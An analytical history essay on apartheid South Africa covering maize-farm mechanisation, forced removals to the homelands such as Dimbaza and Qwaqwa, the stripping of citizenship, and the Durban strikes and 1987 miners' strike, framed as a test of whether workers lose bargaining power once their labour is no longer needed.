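In 1968 a combine was already cheaper than hand harvesting for any farm that produced more than 250 tonnes of maize. De Klerk calculated that hand harvesting would have saved money on no more than about 10 percent of the farms in his sample. Yet combines harvested at most 30 percent of the maize area that year. Most farmers only switched to combines between 1973 and 1977, some of them long after it would have saved them money.

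When De Klerk asked the farmers why they had mechanised, they most often said that they could not find workers. Speed, the unreliability of workers and cost came next, in that order, and high wages came last of the seven main reasons. De Klerk was wary of the complaints about shortage because South African farmers had been making them for years. He quotes L. H. Fisher's study of harvest labour in California, which argued that growers will ask for more workers than the crop requires as long as recruiting costs them little and the community bears the cost of unemployment. In the Western Transvaal, the homelands bore much of the cost of unemployment.

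Still, he found good evidence that men were becoming harder to hire. The real wages of permanent farm workers rose in the early 1970s while their numbers fell, which suggests that men were leaving by choice. Pay was rising even faster in mining, manufacturing and construction. The mines recruited 6,000 men from Bophuthatswana in 1970 and 33,000 in 1976.

The average farm also grew, from 664 hectares in 1968 to 1,155 in 1981, with two thirds of the increase between 1973 and 1977. In nearly a quarter of land purchases, the farmer also bought a combine in the same year or the next. Larger farms made the machines more profitable, and expansion also made it easier to cut jobs. Farmers were reluctant to dismiss permanent workers who had been with them for years, but they had no such ties to the people on land they had just bought or rented, and often did not take them on. Credit was also cheap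 in the mid-1970s, because inflation was higher than the interest rate on loans.

Government policy explains only part of the switch to combines. The state had been making farm machinery cheaper since the 1950s, but this had not persuaded most of these farmers to buy combines. The state introduced a generous tax write-off only in 1977, when the switch was nearly complete, and few farmers said it had influenced them. Removals of Black families from white farms, which were common elsewhere, had little effect here because labour tenancy had already largely disappeared.

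De Klerk concludes that the fundamental cause was the development of new machines abroad. This convincingly explains why the farms mechanised at all, but not why farmers waited until the mid-1970s. The departure of the men, the growth of the farms, the silos and the cheap loans are all more likely explanations for the timing, but his survey cannot separate their effects because they happened at the same time.

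Employers in other industries were also slow to adopt useful machines. *Labour Supply in the South African Economy* (Knight, 1977) describes a mining group whose engineers had introduced mechanical scoops, moving barricades and air-driven sweepers about a decade earlier. The group's mines began to use them widely only when wages rose and the supply of foreign workers became uncertain. A large timber company mechanised faster. It doubled African wages in 1973, which made mechanical loading cheaper than loading by hand, and soon it had cut its African workforce by about 40 percent. One machine for loading railway trucks replaced 48 workers with one. The company also expected 20 to 30 percent more work from each remaining worker.

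The hand reapers of 1968 kept their jobs for several years after a machine could do the work for less, and then most of those jobs disappeared in about four years. Workers could not have judged how secure their jobs were from whether farmers were still hiring them.

### Who lost the work

Women had always made up the largest part of the seasonal teams, and de Klerk concludes that the change hurt women in the homelands most. Their only real alternatives were domestic service in the towns, which was hardly growing, and informal trade, of which nobody kept records. A woman whose harvest earnings had topped up a husband's wage could perhaps manage without them, but he writes that the loss would have been disastrous for a household with no other steady income.

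Even the remaining seasonal work went to fewer households. In 1968 nearly 60 percent of harvesting teams included people who also did the weeding, and by 1981 about 90 percent did.

Men did better than women, at least while the economy was booming. Mining, manufacturing and construction all took on more South African men in the early 1970s, and de Klerk concludes in his thesis that few men became unemployed because of the machines. He is less certain in *Mechanizing Farming*. If better jobs drew the men away, they had work to go to, but if the combines pushed them out, some probably ended up unemployed. He did not follow any of the displaced workers, so he inferred what happened to them, including the women, from national and regional figures on jobs and wages.

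The real wages of permanent workers who kept their jobs rose by about 150 percent between 1970 and 1981, although the true increase may be smaller, because the early figures come from the Department of Agriculture and the last from de Klerk's own survey. Seasonal workers' real pay rose by no more than 20 percent. Farmers knew that drivers of combines and heavy trucks had skills that employers in the towns also wanted. Many approved in principle of a nearby training school for farm workers but were reluctant to send their own men, who tended to leave soon after the course.

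Higher wages did not necessarily make farm families richer, because fewer members of each family now had permanent jobs, and this more than cancelled out the increase in pay. Younger family members were apparently looking for work in the towns, so families on white farms, like those in the homelands, came to depend more on money from relatives in the towns.

### A shortage of workers or a surplus?

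Farmers complained of a shortage of workers while women who used to work for them could find no jobs. Economists in the 1970s were debating whether the whole country was short of workers or short of jobs. Knight laid out the two possibilities at a conference on farm labour in 1976. If the modern economy was adding more jobs than there were new workers, South Africa would eventually run out of unskilled workers, and employers would have to pay them more and train them. People who expected apartheid to reform itself relied on this process. If the economy was adding fewer jobs than there were new workers, the homelands would have to absorb more and more people with nothing to do.

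Employers mostly believed that workers were scarce. In a 1969 survey by the South African Agricultural Union, farmers said they needed another 105,000 African men, and they reported some of the worst shortages in the western Transvaal. Mine managers commonly thought the homelands had few suitable men left. The 1970 census seemed to support them, counting only 284,000 unemployed Africans, or 5.1 percent.

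Knight did not trust the census on unemployment. It did not count a migrant resting between contracts as unemployed if he gave an occupation, and earlier censuses had recorded any homeland man who stated no other occupation as a peasant farmer. Researchers had done little to fill the gap, and Maree (1972), in *The under-utilisation of labour in the Ciskei and Transkei*, still called African unemployment a neglected problem. Johann Maree and P. J. de Vos had surveyed four districts in these two homelands in the 1960s, counting as unemployed only people who had no land or household duties and had not worked for at least four months. By this strict definition, 22.5 percent of the labour force in the Transkei districts and 9.6 percent in the Ciskei districts were unemployed.

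To estimate the number of idle people in the country as a whole, Knight took the African labour force and subtracted everyone who worked outside homeland farming, then the number that homeland farming could keep busy. For the second figure he used the Tomlinson Commission's estimate that the reserves could support 357,000 farming families, and allowed each family one or two full-time workers. This left between 378,000 and 1.63 million idle people in 1970, or 7 to 28 percent of the labour force, depending on how he treated casual farm workers and people the census had missed. Every version of the estimate, however, showed the number rising from 1951 to 1960 and again from 1960 to 1970. He projected 1.5 to 2.1 million for 1980, and thought these figures were probably too optimistic.

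He called this *underemployment* because many people probably shared the shortage of work. A man might spend longer at home between contracts or stop working earlier in life. If homeland men had shared the shortage equally in 1970, each would have spent nearly ten months at home for every twelve months of work.

Employers could complain of a shortage despite a surplus of this size, because a shortage always depends on the wage. Farms paid less than mines, and mines paid less than factories. A man with relatives in work could afford to wait for a factory contract, and the pass laws made him wait in the homeland rather than in town, so the farmer who wanted him saw a shortage. When the gold mines raised their wages after 1973, they soon found many more South African recruits. Some of these men left other jobs, but the mines could hardly have recruited so many if the country had been running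 out of unskilled men.

Later estimates also pointed to a labour surplus. Simkins (1978), in *Measuring and predicting unemployment in South Africa, 1960-1977*, calculated that the number of unemployed people nearly doubled over those years and that the unemployment rate rose from 18.3 to 22.4 percent. Both rates have wide margins of error because the statistics are poor. Even so, a general labour shortage is hard to reconcile with unemployment this high after a decade in which output outside farming had grown by about 6 percent a year.

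Knight found "specific shortages but continuing general surplus" of labour, and the maize farms fit this description closely. Farmers had trouble finding young men at the wages they offered, but not women. Knight estimated that in 1970 between 30 and 41 percent of the female labour force had no work outside homeland farming, compared with 15 to 31 percent of the male labour force. A man who turned down farm work could hope for a contract on the mines, but the mines did not employ women as miners, and few other employers were recruiting women in Bophuthatswana.

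## Dimbaza, Qwaqwa and Transkei: removing people the economy did not employ

While women in Bophuthatswana were running out of seasonal farm work, the government was moving more families to the homelands by truck and train. Parliament also made every Black South African a citizen of a homeland, including people who had never lived in one. Many people lost both their homes and their South African citizenship. A widow sent from Cape Town to the Ciskei in 1969, for example, lost her home that year and her citizenship in 1981, when the Ciskei became nominally independent.

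### General Circular 25 of 1967

In 1967 the Department of Bantu Administration and Development, the ministry responsible for Black South Africans, sent its officials General Circular 25, which set out whom they should resettle in the homelands. The circular called these people "superfluous to the labor market", as quoted in *Forced Removals* on the history website Overcoming Apartheid. Cosmas Desmond, a Catholic priest, summarised the circular in a 1971 book on the removals, and Aitchison (2012) quotes part of his summary in *The Discarded People by Cosmas Desmond (1971)*.

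The circular's list began with the old, the unfit, widows and women with dependent children. It also included doctors, attorneys, traders and industrialists, if officials judged that they were "not essential for serving their compatriots in the European areas", and whole communities whose land was "badly situated", meaning that it lay in a part of the country the government wanted for whites. So officials could class people as superfluous even if they earned a good living. A Black doctor in a township might have had more patients than he could see and still have been considered superfluous, because he did not work for white employers.

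People from the towns were to go to homeland townships or to "denser residential areas". They would keep any pension they already had, and officials could give them extra rations. The difficult case was a woman who was fit to work and had no income. Officials had to find her a job or feed her, and the circular called feeding her an undesirable principle. They were therefore to create jobs for people the department had removed on the ground that the labour market did not need their work. These jobs, "no matter of how inferior a nature", included sweeping streets, weeding pavements, watering trees and cleaning cemeteries, for at most R5 a month (about £3).

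### What the removal figures count

The usual figure for the removals is 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1982. It comes from the Surplus People Project, a group of researchers who published a five-volume report in 1983. *Population relocation and the law* (Haysom and Armstrong, 1984) breaks down most of the total.

| Type of removal, 1960–1982 | People moved |
| --- | --- |
| From white-owned farms | 1,129,000 |
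| Under the Group Areas Act, which divided towns by race | 834,000 |
| From Black townships in white areas ("urban relocation") | 730,000 |
| From "black spots", and to tidy up homeland borders | 614,000 |

A "black spot" was land that Black people owned or occupied in an area the government had assigned to whites. The four rows add up to 3.3 million, so the project's total must include some smaller categories that Haysom and Armstrong leave out.

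Not all of these people went to the homelands. Under the Group Areas Act, the government mainly moved people it classified as Coloured or Indian, from one part of a town to another. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in 1969 that his department had resettled 23,587 Coloured families, 17,723 Indian families and 497 white families under the Act by the previous September. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission therefore exaggerates when it says that all 3.5 million people were moved in support of the homeland programme.

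Without the Group Areas removals, the table's total is just under 2.5 million. Evans gives about the same number for people who moved into new settlements in the homelands or on their edges between 1960 and 1980. In 2019 Evans had given a more cautious estimate of at least a million, and "likely many more". The lower figure is a minimum, so the two are consistent, but the gap between them shows how rough the count is.

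Simkins's estimates of the homelands' population, 4.7 million in 1960 and 11.3 million in 1980, can be used to check the figure of 2.5 million removals, although they also count people born there. According to Haysom and Armstrong, the homelands' share of the African population rose from 39.5 to 54 percent over the same years. If the share had stayed at 39.5 percent, the homelands would have had about 8.3 million people in 1980. Ordinary growth therefore explains more than half of the increase, which leaves about 3 million people. That is fairly close to the number of removals, once children born after a move are included. The government also redrew some homeland borders to take in places where Black people already lived, which added to the homelands' population without anyone moving.

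### Dimbaza

Dimbaza lies in what was the Ciskei, about 11 kilometres north-west of King William's Town. According to South African History Online's *Dimbaza Eastern Cape*, the first people arrived by truck in December 1967, and most of the early residents came between December 1968 and February 1969. There were 203 families from Middelburg, in a farming district of the Cape, 67 from Burgersdorp and 39 from Cape Town. More than three quarters of the residents had lived in their previous homes for over ten years.

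The government first put them in wooden huts with zinc roofs. It then built two-roomed houses of cement and asbestos, without floors or ceilings. Running water took a year to arrive. The state handed out monthly rations because people were close to starving.

By May 1969 Dimbaza had about 90 graves, 70 of them children's. Most of the children were under two and had died of malnutrition, tuberculosis, measles or other preventable causes. When coffins ran out, families buried some of them in tomato boxes. About 2,000 children were living in Dimbaza at the time, roughly thirty for every child's grave, and most families had been there for less than six months.

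The minister gave Parliament figures from the same year that show how the residents got by. *The Resettlement of Africans in South Africa* (Cluver, 1969), a paper for the Black Sash, collects them under Dimbaza's earlier name, Mnxesha.

| Dimbaza in 1969 | Men | Women | Children |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents | 348 | 508 | 2,041 |
| Working elsewhere as migrants | 162 | 27 | – |
| Drawing an old-age pension | 55 | 111 | – |
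| Planting grass on a state work scheme | – | 80 | – |
| Receiving state aid without work | 21 | 53 | 264 |

Only 30 adults had kept their jobs after the move, and six worked in King William's Town. The grass-planting was the sort of work the circular had recommended. By March 1969 the state had spent R193,000 on the settlement, or about R67 per resident.

Nearly half the men were migrant workers whose labour employers elsewhere still wanted, so they were hardly superfluous in the circular's sense. The government had mainly moved their families out of the white areas. There was one migrant's wage for every fifteen residents, and the nearest industrial city was East London, where a contract worker could not bring his wife and children.

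### What publicity changed

Desmond researched his book, *The Discarded People*, by driving an old Volkswagen Beetle to the resettlement sites, often where there were no proper roads, according to an obituary on the website of Abahlali baseMjondolo, a shack dwellers' movement. The Christian Institute, a church organisation opposed to apartheid, published the book. In May 1972 David Russell, a clergyman who worked near Dimbaza, began trying to live for six months on the state pension for old Black people, and wrote regular open letters about it to the minister, M. C. Botha.

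The film *Last Grave at Dimbaza* followed in 1974. Nana Mahomo, a South African exile, and his team had shot it without the government's permission. CBS News describes their pictures of the children's graveyard as some of the only visual evidence of the removals. Desai recounts in *Social justice activist to the last breath* that the film closes with graves that parents had marked with plastic feeding bottles, and with a long row of empty graves dug for more children.

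In 1969 the minister had said that no industry was planned near Dimbaza. After the protests the government made the town a showpiece of industrial development. It offered investors rebates on power and water and paid part of their wage bills. After 1981 the Ciskei charged them a flat tax of 15 percent. More than twenty factories opened. The town got better houses, shops, telephones and a police station, and some families moved there by choice because houses were hard to find elsewhere.

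The government was also subsidising factories in other remote places, so the publicity may not have been the only reason factories came to Dimbaza. But Cluver had already noticed in 1969 that conditions seemed to improve faster at settlements that newspapers had written about. At Mondhlo, in northern Natal, officials put 2,000 people in tents with no water or sanitation at the start of the winter of 1963, and at least 77 caught typhoid. After the press reported it, piped water arrived within a year.

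The residents of these places had almost no bargaining power as workers, because most of them had no work to withhold. They had some influence over the government because it wanted other countries to accept its homelands, and pictures of dead children made that harder. This influence depended on outsiders paying attention, and most of the resettlement sites never had a film made about them.

The factories did not mean that employers had begun to need Dimbaza's workers. Wages were low, and unemployment was 35 percent even at its lowest. When the incentives ended after 1994, most of the firms left, and unemployment rose to around 70 percent.

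### Qwaqwa

Dimbaza was small compared with the homeland of Qwaqwa, a mountainous enclave beside Lesotho, whose population grew from 24,000 in 1970 to 400,000 in 1982. Evans, who takes these numbers from the anthropologist John Sharp, describes the increase as 2,000 percent, but it is about 1,570 percent, equivalent to the population doubling roughly every three years.

Most of the newcomers had lived on white-owned farms, often nearby. The largest group of people who moved to the homelands overall also came a short distance from farms, and many of them never encountered the police. In the cities, however, police rounded up families, sometimes at gunpoint, and loaded them onto government trucks without telling them where they were going.

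Farm families could legally be removed from their homes in several ways. A worker's right to live on a farm usually ended with his job. If he stayed, he became a "squatter", whom an official could evict at once, and the farmer could be prosecuted for letting him stay. The government stopped issuing new licences for squatters in 1969. Labour tenants typically worked for the farmer for six months of the year in return for land to plough and graze. From the 1960s the government ended this arrangement district by district, and in 1979 it outlawed labour tenancy in the whole country.

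Early on, the state organised many of the farm removals itself. Later, individual farmers carried out more of them, one family at a time. Haysom and Armstrong attribute the removals to mechanisation, the merging of farms into larger ones, white farmers' fears for their safety, and the wish to get rid of workers who were old, injured, unreliable or "cheeky". Some families left because they expected to be evicted and hoped to get a plot in a resettlement area. Officials encouraged them with promises of "a land of milk and honey", a phrase chosen to appeal to the many farm families who belonged to Zionist churches.

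Evans does not regard such moves as voluntary, since the alternative was to wait for eviction with nowhere to go. But as schools and services in the settlements slowly improved in the late 1960s, younger adults moved there from the farms to get an education for their children or a house away from their elders. Cluver met people who were glad to have a house in a place where nobody demanded to see their passes, and thought their gladness showed how dreadful their lives had been before. But nearly all of them complained that they had no work and no money.

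### Living on other people's wages

Officials called the new villages *closer settlements*. Families there each got between an eighth and a quarter of an acre, enough for a house and perhaps some vegetables. They could not bring their cattle, because there was no grazing. Only people who had owned more than 20 morgen (about 17 hectares) before the move got farmland in exchange, and many of those removed had owned no land.

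Wolpe argued that employers could pay migrants less than their families' upkeep cost because the families also had a harvest. A closer settlement could not provide that harvest. In the invented example, the plot's yield fell from 30 to almost nothing, so a wage or some other income had to cover nearly all of the 100. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the reserves had once helped to support workers for the cities, but now relatives with jobs in distant industries were supporting the growing population of the homelands.

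A household's welfare therefore depended mostly on whether someone in it had a job elsewhere and sent money home. Evans finds that families with such *remittances* managed better, while the others relied on rations, seasonal farm work or odd jobs building the settlement. At Ilinge, near Queenstown, men could earn R16.50 a month building houses for the next arrivals. Women and children cleared land for R5 or R6, close to the limit in the circular. At Sada, another Ciskei settlement, nearly half of about 7,000 residents needed government rations, which officials calculated at R1.70 a month for an adult and R1.40 for a child. The old-age pension was never more than R54 a year, but it could be the largest regular income in a household without a wage.

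Remittances were an unreliable income. They depended on each worker's decision to send money home, and families without a worker received none. The removals had separated many couples, and some of the men who left on contract never came back. If a worker lost his job, fell ill or started another household in town, his family had no claim on his employer.

People who lived close enough to a city commuted instead. Workers who lived in Stinkwater, 34 miles from Pretoria, had to leave home at four in the morning and got back at nine at night. Many younger women could not get the better-paid contracts and went to the towns illegally, risking arrest for the kind of journey their husbands and brothers made with the government's approval.

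### Transkei and the loss of citizenship

The government could move only a limited number of people by truck, and the economy still needed millions of Black workers in the white areas, so the government changed those workers' legal status. The Bantu Homelands Citizenship Act of 1970 made every Black South African a citizen of one of the homelands. Officials could assign someone to a homeland on the basis of birth, language or family ties, even if he had spent his whole life in Johannesburg. At first this made little practical difference because homeland citizens remained South African citizens, but they would lose their South African citizenship when their homeland became independent.

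Transkei was the first homeland to become self-governing. It appealed to officials because of its size and because its council had criticised the government less than other Black representatives had. Kaizer Matanzima was one of the few Transkei chiefs who praised the Bantu Authorities Act of 1951. Most were unenthusiastic, but in 1955 the chiefs accepted the policy after officials promised them money and more authority. A constitution of 1963 gave Transkei a legislative assembly in which unelected chiefs outnumbered elected members. Matanzima led its government, and in 1976 the South African government recognised Transkei as independent.

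The government had once intended a homeland to show that it was politically mature, well administered and economically developed before it became independent, but it dropped these conditions to speed up independence. *A Survey of Race Relations, 1967* reports that supporters of the policy were already pointing out that small African states could be independent even if they were in scattered pieces and unlikely to be economically viable.

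After Transkei, Bophuthatswana took independence in 1977, Venda in 1979 and the Ciskei in 1981. By then about eight million people had lost their South African citizenship, including many who did not live in the four homelands but were assigned to them by law. The women of Bophuthatswana who still went to the maize harvest in 1981 went as foreigners. Rikhoto, the machine operator from Germiston, remained a South African because his homeland, Gazankulu, never took independence.

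Everyone whom officials assigned to Transkei lost South African citizenship on the same day, whether or not they had a job. The physical removals had roughly separated the people employers wanted from those they did not. Taking away citizenship let employers keep their workers while the state stopped counting those workers as its own. The South African History Archive's *Context*, an introduction to its material on land and removals, describes the aim as a country in which Black people would work on travel documents and permits, and another state would be responsible for them.

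### Who paid for independence

Overcoming Apartheid describes welfare as one of the burdens that the South African government hoped to transfer to the homelands. On paper, the Ciskei was responsible for supporting an old woman who had become its citizen. But the homelands had little to tax. Transkei's people lived mostly on migrants' wages, which came from an economy that Transkei's government did not control.

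Pretoria therefore kept giving each homeland government an annual grant, plus loans. In 1971, five years before Transkei's independence, Parliament considered about R100 million in ordinary spending and R87 million in loans for all the work of the department that oversaw the homelands, according to Hansard. Much of the money that reached the homelands paid for officials, and in remote areas a government post was one of the few jobs available. According to South African History Online, the Ciskei had little employment outside government, government projects and factories that South Africa sponsored.

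Legal independence thus ended the South African government's formal duty to support these people, but it still bore most of the cost. Its grants gave it control over the homelands. It could cut the budget of a leader who displeased it, and according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, South African forces overthrew some homeland rulers and kept others in power. The change still mattered to residents, because money they might have claimed as citizens now came as a grant from one government to another, and most of them could not vote for the government that provided it.

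### Why other countries refused

Only South Africa and, later, the other homelands that had taken independence recognised Transkei. Transkei's poverty cannot be the whole reason, because other governments accepted the independence that Britain gave Lesotho and Swaziland in the 1960s. Evans points out that Transkei compared favourably with these tiny neighbours. Lesotho also depended heavily on wages from South African mines.

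Independence gave the people of Lesotho, who had been British subjects, a country of their own, whereas the people of Transkei had been South Africans, although without the vote, and many lost that citizenship against their will. A government that recognised Transkei would have accepted that millions of Black South Africans had no claim on South Africa. Steve Biko, a leader of the Black Consciousness movement, called the homelands "the greatest single fraud ever invented by white politicians", and the United Nations largely took the same view.

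This outcome was less certain at the time than it looks now. For many years politicians in Britain and the United States would not rule out recognition, because some of them saw the homelands as a conservative alternative to majority rule. Israel had close ties with several homeland governments. The growth of the international campaign against apartheid, and the protests that spread through South Africa from 1976, made recognition politically very damaging just as Pretoria was asking for it. People who lost their South African citizenship became citizens of a state that almost no other country recognised.

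### Were people removed because nobody needed them?

The circular called people superfluous and told officials where to send them, which gives some reason to think they were removed because their work was no longer needed. Overcoming Apartheid also states that mechanisation was the main reason for removals from farms, the largest category of removals.

The dates do not fit this explanation very well. White farmers were still complaining of a labour shortage in 1969, when a deputy minister told Parliament that the government had resettled about 900,000 people since 1959. Most maize farmers in the Western Transvaal had not yet switched to combine harvesters, though other machines may have led to some of these early removals.

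Farmers could want more labour and still want fewer Black families on the land. A tenant family occupied ground that a farmer with a tractor could plough for himself, and owed him only half a year's work. He might prefer full-time workers with no fields of their own, plus a team from the homelands at harvest. After being evicted, some of the same people could come back to the farm for seasonal work. On this reading, farmers were changing the terms on which they got labour, and they still wanted the work of some of the people they evicted.

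Sometimes the government overruled employers. Labour control boards made farmers dismiss workers whom the boards considered surplus to the farmers' immediate needs. In a 1967 debate recorded in Hansard, a member of parliament explained that all workers from outside South Africa who held jobs in the Western Cape would have to leave on six months' notice, and that none could stay "simply for the convenience of the employer". An exception was possible for someone particularly old or infirm. Economic use was therefore not the government's main test in the Western Cape, since it was sending away foreigners whom employers wanted and considering mercy for those who could no longer work.

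The removals from "black spots" are also hard to reconcile with the claim. The Mogopa community had pooled its money to buy land in the Ventersdorp district of the Western Transvaal. One of its elders told Haysom and Armstrong that they had hoped to escape the supervision of white officials and to stop surrendering grain and animals to white landlords. They had bought the land partly to avoid working for others, and the government removed them because of the land's location, not because their labour was no longer needed.

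Evans argues that the removals of the 1960s had mainly political causes. In 1960 police killed 69 people at a protest against the pass laws in Sharpeville, and the government was fighting a rural revolt in Pondoland, in eastern Transkei. She argues that repression was officials' main concern when they planned the resettlement villages, and that they borrowed methods colonial armies had used to separate rebels from people who might help them. In a study of two settlements in the northern Ciskei, Evans examines how resettlement extended the state's influence through local patronage. Residents who depended on officials for a house or rations had good reason not to offend them.

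Dimbaza served this purpose as well. *Ex prisoners in chronic poverty*, a report based on a visit by the newspaper Voice, found that the government had sent at least 86 families of political prisoners there during the 1960s. Many of the official restrictions on them had expired, but in practice they still could not leave, and few had found work. Their unemployment was a result of being sent to Dimbaza rather than the reason officials sent them there.

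The removals themselves put many people out of work. In Dimbaza's first years, only 30 of 856 adults kept their previous jobs. Families sent to Limehill, in Natal, had lived near the town where many of them worked until the government moved them more than twenty miles away. Officials could then point to settlements full of people without work.

Falling demand for Black labour does not fully explain why the removals happened. Segregation, white farmers' demands and fear of revolt would have produced large removals even with full employment. It better explains whom the government chose once it had decided to reduce the Black population of the white areas. A man with a work contract could return to the city, but his wife, children and parents could not. Townspeople without secure residence rights often lost permission to stay when they lost their jobs. Being useful to an employer gave a person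 some protection, though often less than employers would have liked. People without that protection were easier to remove, and their removal did not cost voters much.

The way the removals ended also suggests that demand for labour did not determine the policy. The Surplus People Project estimated that the government planned to move 1,765,000 more people. Unemployment had risen so much since 1960 that officials could have called far more people superfluous in the 1980s than when the removals began. Yet in 1985 the government suspended the resettlement of unwilling communities while it reviewed the policy, according to *Real Change at Last?* in the magazine Reality. Resistance had spread by then, and most of the planned removals never took place.

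## The strikes of 1973 to 1987: what workers who were still needed could obtain

When the government suspended its removals in 1985, Black workers had legal trade unions and many townships were in revolt. Apartheid ended nine years later. A common explanation is that white South Africans had to share power because the economy could not run without Black workers. Some writers on AI rely on the same idea when they warn that citizens will lose bargaining power once machines do their jobs. South Africa is a useful test of this idea because the same government ruled millions of people whom employers needed and millions whom they did not.

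### Durban, 1973

Black workers had gone on strike many times before 1973 and usually lost. In 1946, 74,000 African miners struck for higher pay. Police drove some of them underground at bayonet point, nine men died, and the strike ended within four days. In *The Durban Strikes 1973*, Richard Turner (1974) blames such defeats on state repression and on the many unemployed people who could replace unskilled strikers. Strikes by Africans were illegal, and between 1962 and 1968 no more than about 2,000 Africans a year seem to have joined one.

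On 9 January 1973 about 2,000 workers went on strike at Coronation Brick and Tile, a Durban firm that housed migrant workers in hostels. Over the next three months the strikes spread to more than 60,000 workers at probably more than 150 firms. Most of these workers commuted from nearby parts of the KwaZulu homeland. The largest strike was at the Frame Group's textile mills. According to South African History Online, more than 7,000 people walked out there over a basic wage of R6 a week.

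No union called the strikes. Workers gathered at the factory and shouted for more money, most often R20 a week, which would have raised their pay by 50 to 100 percent. They usually refused to elect a committee because they expected managers to punish its members. The Durban Chamber of Commerce advised firms to announce a single increase and stand by it rather than bargain. Many employers dismissed everyone, invited them to reapply at a slightly higher wage, and took most of them back. Armed police watched the crowds but did not force anyone back to work.

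Most strikers returned within days because they had no savings. One employer told workers who struck on a Friday that they could manage only a day or two without pay, but would be all right if they could hold out for a month. When they struck again on Monday, he threatened to dismiss them, and they returned to work on Tuesday. At most firms, however, strikers won raises of R1.50 to R2.50 a week, roughly 8 to 21 percent for a worker earning R12 to R18 a week. Many firms that had not had a strike raised wages to avoid one.

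Turner's team asked 95 African workers what had made the strikers think a strike would help. Many said they were poor or that everything else had failed. One pointed out that a firm could not dismiss everyone at once, and a tea-maker on R10.45 a week answered that "employers are employers because of workers". Many of the 95 were visitors to a workers' benefit society, so they may have been more assertive than most. In a broader survey of 350 African men in Durban in 1971 and 1972, the sociologist Lawrence Schlemmer had found that about half were aware of Black labour's potential power. Only a tenth talked about using that power through strikes or politics, and about 40 percent felt powerless.

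Unemployment was high in 1973, so employers could have found other workers. But a mill that replaced its whole workforce would have lost production while the new workers learned the job, and a raise of R2 a week per worker was probably cheaper. Strikers could get a raise as long as it cost less than replacing them, which helps to explain why they won so much less than they asked for.

### Legal unions, at first without the migrants

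According to Lichtenstein (2013), in *From Durban to Wiehahn*, the government's belated answer to the strikes was a commission it appointed in 1977 under Nicolas Wiehahn, a law professor. In May 1979 the commission recommended that all workers should be free to join unions and that the government should stop reserving certain jobs for whites. Until then African workers had not counted as "employees" in labour law.

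Lichtenstein disputes accounts that give enlightened employers much of the credit, and the evidence he cites is fairly strong. In a 1977 survey of nearly 1,600 firms, two thirds were satisfied with the existing system, which let them deal with Black workers through "liaison committees", half of whose members the employer appointed. By 1979 there were 2,626 of these committees and only 302 elected by workers alone. The government hoped to control the unions by making them register, and wanted a labour system that would look acceptable abroad.

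The first version of the new law excluded contract migrants. *Trade union rights*, an article from 1979, points out that they were the majority of the African workforce. The government called them "temporary workers" in a policy paper, although many had been renewing their contracts for years, as Rikhoto had in Germiston. Employers needed the migrants' work as much as other workers', but the state still regarded them as residents of the homelands. Independent unions condemned the exclusion, and some refused to register. The government dropped the exclusion in September 1979, just before the law took effect. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, a 1981 law extended union rights to foreign migrants too, but barred unions from having their headquarters in the independent homelands and from giving money to people on illegal strikes.

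The historian Hermann Giliomee, whom Lichtenstein cites, thought that once Black people had rights at work but none in politics, their unions were almost bound to fight for political rights. They soon did. In November 1984, 800,000 Black workers stayed away from work for two days over rents and poor schooling, which their employers could do little about. *Recent South African Labor Legislation* reports that the strike closed half the factories in Pretoria, Johannesburg and the industrial towns to the east. Unions, student groups and political organisations had jointly called the strike, so it combined the power of workers with the anger of many people who had no jobs.

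### The end of influx control

The need for workers' labour is a weaker explanation for the end of the pass laws in 1986. Rikhoto's court victory had helped migrants with long service, but most people who went to town illegally had no such claim. Greenberg's *State Against the Market in South Africa* counts about 4.5 million influx control prosecutions during the 1970s.

Greenberg argued in the early 1980s, while the laws were still in force, that the system was undermining itself. The controls kept people in homelands that had very little work, which gave them more reason to leave. Officials responded with more rules, inspectors and courts, at growing expense, and people found ways round these too. At mine recruiting offices in Transkei, KwaZulu and Lebowa, 300 to 500 people usually stood at the door each morning for perhaps 50 jobs. Recruiters in Transkei had put up security fences to keep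 the crowds out. Some homeland labour bureaux went for months without a single vacancy, so a person who waited for permission to work in town might wait indefinitely.

People whom no employer had asked for had no labour to withhold, but they could move to the cities despite the pass laws. So many moved that observers, Evans notes, often took the repeal of these laws as an admission that they had failed to stop Africans from coming. She adds that the state went on controlling movement in other ways. Even so, these migrants had made a central part of apartheid too expensive to enforce.

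### The miners' strike of 1987

By 1987 the National Union of Mineworkers, founded five years earlier, was the largest union in the country. Cyril Ramaphosa, later president of South Africa, was its general secretary. On 9 August the union began a strike for a 30 percent wage increase. The Chamber of Mines had already imposed increases of 15 to 23 percent and would not discuss more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mineworkers' Strike Ends in S. Africa*, the union counted more than 340,000 strikers out of about 600,000 Black miners, while the Chamber counted no more than 240,000.

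*NUM strengthened by strike* explains that the union had won concessions in earlier disputes because Anglo American, the largest mining company, broke with the other companies and raised its workers' pay. This time the companies stayed united, much as they had when they recruited workers jointly. Many strikers barricaded themselves in the hostels, and some managers cut off their food and power.

In the third week Anglo American began mass dismissals. It started with two of its most marginal shafts, according to Moodie (2012) in *NUM defining events*, presumably because it had least to lose there. The union considered sending men back to work at the threatened shafts while the others stayed out, but its head office feared that this would divide the strikers. By the end, the companies had dismissed 45,000 men according to *Time*, or 54,000 according to the social history *NUM, the 1987 strike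 and its Aftermath*. When Ramaphosa heard that Anglo American had decided to dismiss its entire workforce, the union ended the three-week strike. The miners got better holiday pay and death benefits, but no further wage increase.

The strikers were in a weak position. The law allowed them to strike but also allowed employers to dismiss them for it, and it banned strike funds. The Christian Science Monitor's *Striking miners' retreat deals setback to black activism in S. Africa* noted that Black workers often supported five or six relatives, and that the mines could readily find replacements in the homelands and neighbouring countries. The people queuing for work outside the recruiting offices weakened the miners' position even without replacing them.

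The companies needed miners, but not these particular miners, and they were willing to take large losses to show it. The strike shut about a third of the gold and coal mines and cost an estimated R250 million in lost revenue, more than it would have cost to meet the wage demand. A threat to strike can raise an employer's first offer even if the strike later fails, so the union may still have influenced the increase that the companies imposed before the strike. That increase was well above the average in other industries.

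The Christian Science Monitor first reported that the union had secured the reinstatement of some 40,000 men. Ramaphosa believed he had such an agreement, but the Chamber denied it. *NUM, the 1987 strike and its Aftermath*, which is more reliable because it was written later, reports that about 40,000 men never got their jobs back and that the industry blacklisted them. Buses took the men to the homelands and to countries such as Lesotho. Parliament had repealed the pass laws the year before, but a miner who lived in a company hostel still lost his bed along with his job. These men had been able to stop production together on the mines, but now they were scattered among villages and had no employer to put pressure on. Many more miners would join them as the industry cut jobs in the following years.

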